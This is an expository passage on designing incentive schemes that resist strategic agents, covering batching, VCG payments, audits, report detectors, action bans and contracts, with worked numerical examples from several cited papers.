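Any learning method can work with a delay of D rounds if the planner runs D copies of it in rotation. With a delay of 47, one copy handles rounds 1, 48, 95 and so on. But each copy learns from only one round in 47, so the planner's total regret can be 47 times as large. Holding the terms fixed for a batch of rounds and then learning from the whole batch is usually less wasteful. With simple batches, though, an agent's behaviour in the last round of a batch affects its terms in the next round. The planner can prevent this by alternating between two copies of the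 method, so that each copy's batch is followed by a batch from the other. This at most doubles the planner's regret.

Batching works well for a seller looking for the best price, which is much like finding the smallest sufficient bonus. Ignoring logarithms, the seller's regret over T rounds grows as √T + T_γ, where T_γ reflects the buyer's patience. In a million rounds with a buyer whose discount factor is 0.99, the two terms are 1,000 and 100, so the buyer's patience adds little to the regret.

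Infrequent revisions are a bigger drawback in short schemes. If the planner in the 20-round example revised its bonus only every five rounds, it would offer 0, 0.5, 1 and finally 1.5. An agent with a cost of 1 would comply in the last five rounds and couldn't gain by waiting. The planner would pay 7.5 instead of 49.5, but it would get five rounds of compliance instead of nine. Raising the bonus by 1.5 each time would produce a sufficient offer sooner, but the agent would then earn 20 after costs by waiting for a bonus of 3, compared with 7.5 by accepting 1.5.

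Slow revision can even help the agent if the planner measures briefly and then relies on the result for a long time. The paper mill in Maine lost money for a few days while the operator set its baseline, then profited for as long as that baseline stayed in place. The measuring period has to be long enough that the agent loses more by pretending than it gains afterwards.

### Basing an agent's terms on the others

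The planner can also calculate each agent's rewards and penalties without using that agent's own behaviour. In the earlier example, 100 agents receive a shared bonus that rises by 0.5 times the fraction that refuse. If the planner instead computes each agent's bonus from the behaviour of the other 99, an agent can't raise its own bonus by refusing alone.

Agents with a common owner can still refuse on each other's behalf. Under the shared bonus, an owner needed seven agents to profit from a joint refusal in round 4. The new calculation raises that number to eight, since seven agents would lose 3.5 and gain about 3.4, while eight would lose 4 and gain about 4.5. It also brings back the comparability problem, because the planner can learn little from the other agents' refusals about an agent whose cost is unusual.

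The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism mentioned earlier, the best known of what economists call Groves mechanisms, works on the same principle. The agents report what each outcome is worth to them in money, and the planner chooses the one with the highest total. Each agent then pays

the best total the others could have had without it − the total the others get in the chosen outcome

Suppose a loading bay costs 10 to open and is worth 8 to A and 7 to B. The planner opens it because the total value of 15 exceeds the cost. Without A, the bay would stay closed, and B and the planner would neither gain nor lose anything. With the bay open, B gains 7 and the planner spends 10, a combined loss of 3, so A pays 3. By the same calculation, B pays 2. A's report of the bay's value affects whether it opens but not how much A pays if it does. If A reported less than 3, the bay would stay closed and A would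 lose a net gain of 5. Exaggerating would gain A nothing.

The same example has a budget deficit, because the two payments cover only half the cost of the bay. The agents can also easily exploit it by colluding. If both report a value of 20, either report alone is enough to open the bay, so neither agent pays. They would profit from this lie even if the bay were worth only 2 to each of them, and the planner would then spend 10 to produce a benefit of 4.

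These payments make honesty the best choice in a single decision, but an agent may still lie to improve its terms in later ones. Suppose a computing centre with a limited supply of energy assigns one machine per round. The planner keeps an internal price for energy and raises it when consumption runs ahead of the budget, so an agent can underbid now to make later rounds cheaper. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) combines three measures against this. The winner pays for its energy plus the highest competing bid, net of that competitor's energy cost. The energy price stays fixed within each epoch, a long block of rounds. In a few random rounds, the planner picks an agent and a price between 0 and 1 at random, and gives that agent the machine only if its reported value is at least that price.

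The random rounds make every lie costly. In an ordinary round, a small exaggeration often costs nothing because the same agent would have won anyway. In a random round, an agent that values the machine at 0.5 but reports 0.7 overpays whenever the price falls between those two numbers. This costs the agent an average of 0.02 each time the planner picks it.

Freezing the energy price slows the planner's learning. With a standard learning method, the upper bound on lost welfare over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), or 10,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Dai and colleagues reduce this to √T, or 1,000, by using past reports to forecast demand. No method can achieve a better rate, even with honest agents, but there is still no known efficient way to compute the forecasts exactly. The theorem covers agents that discount the future. It proves that a nearly honest equilibrium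 exists, but not that agents will always find it.

In a simulation, the same team trained agents with Q-learning over 1,000 repetitions of a 1,000-round game. The agents learned to misreport under a standard allocation method but reported almost truthfully under the new scheme. Some of the misreporting was probably ordinary overbidding, since the standard method lacks the payments that make overbidding costly. But adding the payments alone didn't make the agents report honestly, which suggests that the link to later prices matters too.

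### Comparing agents' reports

Some planners, such as a food bank distributing donations, can't charge anyone. *Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents* (Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi, 2022) studies a planner that gives each agent a fixed share of the items and tries to match items to the agents that value them most.

Suppose two agents are each due half of 1,200 items, and their values for each item are random numbers between 0 and 1. If both report their values honestly, each gets a total value of 400. If one agent instead reports 1 for every item it values above 0.5 and 0 for the rest, it gets the half of the items it values most. Its total rises to 450 and its partner's falls to 300.

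Yin and colleagues let the planner update its allocation rule only after 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, so a million rounds involve about 20 updates. A detector compares the distribution of each agent's reports with everyone else's. If the gap is too large, all allocation stops, and the liar loses everything it would have received later. The permitted gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. If n agents share T items and all but one are honest, the other agent's maximum gain from lying grows roughly as √(nT), so its gain per item tends to zero as T grows.

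The liar in the example would be easy to recognise, because it never reports anything between 0 and 1. But the detector would need about 86,000 rounds to act even in this case, given the constants in the proof and a 5% allowance for error. A practical version would need a stricter threshold.

The larger limitation is that all agents must draw their values from the same distribution, so an honest agent with unusual needs would look like a liar. Stopping the scheme for everyone also lets a hostile participant easily shut it down.

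### Audits and hidden tests

Audits let a planner check agents' reports even when the agents have nothing in common. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) considers a planner that gives an item to the agent with the highest report and sometimes pays for an audit to find out what the item was worth to that agent. The planner can't take the item back, but it excludes agents it catches lying from all later rounds.

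If an item is worth at most 1 and the planner audits with probability p, an agent that lies gains at most 1 and has a probability p of losing all its future benefit. Honesty is therefore better for any agent that expects to gain at least 1/p in the future. With K agents, the total welfare loss is at most K(K − 1)/p, however long the scheme runs. For five agents and a 10% chance of an audit, this limit is 200.

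This threat weakens near the end, when agents have little left to lose. Dai and colleagues therefore raise the audit probability as the remaining time shrinks, and audit agents that seldom win more often. The planner must estimate how often each agent would win if all were honest. Since agents might distort these estimates, the planner lets them flag any they consider biased. The method reduces the loss to at most K² for K agents, or 25 for five agents, while the number of audits grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

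The adaptive version saves audits only in long schemes. Suppose each of the five agents wins a fifth of the time and the planner withholds any item whose winner reports a value below 0.5. By the paper's formula, the adaptive version needs about 8,200 audits over a million rounds, plus some for the initial estimates, compared with 100,000 at a fixed 10% audit rate. Over 10,000 rounds, the adaptive version needs about 3,400 audits and the fixed version only 1,000. Both versions also depend on exclusion being permanent, so they fail if a banned agent's owner can register a new agent.

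An audit can also target behaviour that satisfies the planner's measure without serving its purpose. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Jeong and Oh, 2025) examines such behaviour when organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. The central server has access only to what each participant sends it, so a participant rewarded for its score may try to raise the score rather than improve the model.

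Their manipulability index is the most a participant can gain, after costs, from changes that don't improve the shared result. In their model, the index is at most

g²/(2(k + α))

Here g is the strength of the reward for changes that raise the score without improving the result, k measures how difficult such changes already are, and α is the strength of the added sanctions. If g and k are both 1, reducing this bound from 0.5 to 0.05 requires α = 9. If the server first halves g by choosing a better measure, α = 1.5 is enough. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend improving the measure before increasing the sanctions.

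One proposal is to use test data that participants never see and randomly timed challenges. Both make it harder to raise the score without improving the model being tested. These measures mainly address loopholes in a given rule and would not by themselves stop an agent from holding out for better terms. The evidence comes from simulations built on the proposal's own theoretical model, so it confirms that model's internal logic more than it predicts what real organisations would do.

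### Forbidding actions

Oesterle proposes leaving rewards unchanged and forbidding some actions. The planner then needs no money for bonuses, and a closed road stops drivers who ignore tolls as well as those who can't afford them. Braess's paradox shows that a ban can raise welfare. Oesterle also gives a small game in which two agents each choose a, b or c. The game is the same for both, so the table lists only one agent's reward.

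| Agent's action | Partner chooses a | Partner chooses b | Partner chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The only equilibrium is for both agents to choose c, which gives a welfare of 2. If the planner forbids c, each agent does better with b than with a, whatever the other does, so both choose b and welfare rises to 4.

In a game with only two actions, banning one leaves the agents no choice. Forbidding defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma would raise welfare from 2 to 6, but the planner would then dictate the agents' behaviour rather than influence it. Oesterle considers bans inappropriate in such games.

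Bans that apply to everyone also fail when the best outcome requires agents to do different things. In another of Oesterle's games, the agents get 8 in total if both choose c and 9 if one chooses b and the other c. Forbidding c leaves them with at most 4. The planner could give each agent its own bans, but in this game that means deciding who gets 6 and who gets 3. Oesterle instead suggests conditions, such as admitting only drivers who stay on a motorway for more than 20 miles. Oesterle also suggests lotteries, such as opening an entrance to a random 30% of cars, though these treat drivers equally only on average.

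Finding the best ban is also hard. With ten actions, a planner could leave any of 1,023 sets of actions open to everyone. If the planner chooses a separate set for each of five agents, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. As with bonuses, trying small adjustments is a poor way to find the best option. For road networks with n junctions, Oesterle cites Roughgarden's proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of less than n/2 of the best, unless P = NP.

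A fixed ban is as safe as a fixed bonus against agents that try to anticipate the scheme, but the right ban often depends on what the agents are doing. One of Oesterle's combined Braess networks serves two groups of drivers, here called X and Y. The table shows the travel time of whichever group is larger.

| | Mostly group X | Mostly group Y |
|---|---|---|
| All roads open | 17 steps | 25 steps |
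| One road closed | 15 steps | 26 steps |
| Two roads closed | 18 steps | 24 steps |

A planner that wants the shortest trips has to adjust the closures as demand changes. The owner of a fleet in group Y might then send empty vehicles along its route until the planner closes the second road. These trips would be pointless if the planner kept the closures fixed, so this is exploitation in the same sense as holding out for a bonus.

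One of Oesterle's own methods has a similar weakness. It forbids actions that have often led to bad outcomes, assuming that past behaviour predicts future behaviour, so a strategic agent can choose its actions to influence later bans. Oesterle acknowledges that agents adapt to get around a planner's interventions and lists manipulability as an open question. The third objection to added rewards therefore also applies to adaptive bans, as do remedies such as delay and batching.

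Finally, someone has to enforce a ban. The operator of a digital marketplace can reject a forbidden order before it takes effect, but a city that closes a road needs barriers or police. If drivers can ignore the closure and risk a fine, the ban becomes a sanction, and its effect again depends on how much they mind paying.

### Contracts between agents

Agents can sometimes solve a dilemma by agreeing on penalties themselves. Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which an agent that defects on a cooperator pays its partner 2. Defecting on a cooperator then yields 2 instead of 4, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is now better whatever the partner does, and when both cooperate, neither pays.

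This kind of contract needs only a court or a program to enforce it, not a planner with a budget. Nobody has to compare the agents' rewards, since each agent signs only if it expects to benefit. The terms are fixed until both agents agree to change them, so neither can gain by misleading a planner that is still learning.

Larger groups find it harder to agree. In the public-goods game from earlier, five agents can each contribute 1 to a pool that doubles and is shared equally. If all five sign a contract to contribute, each gains 1. If one stays out while the others contribute, it gains 1.6 and they gain 0.6 each, so every agent would rather be the one that doesn't sign. The agents can remove this temptation by making the contract take effect only if everyone signs, because an agent that refuses then gains nothing. But this gives each agent a veto, which it can use to demand a larger share.
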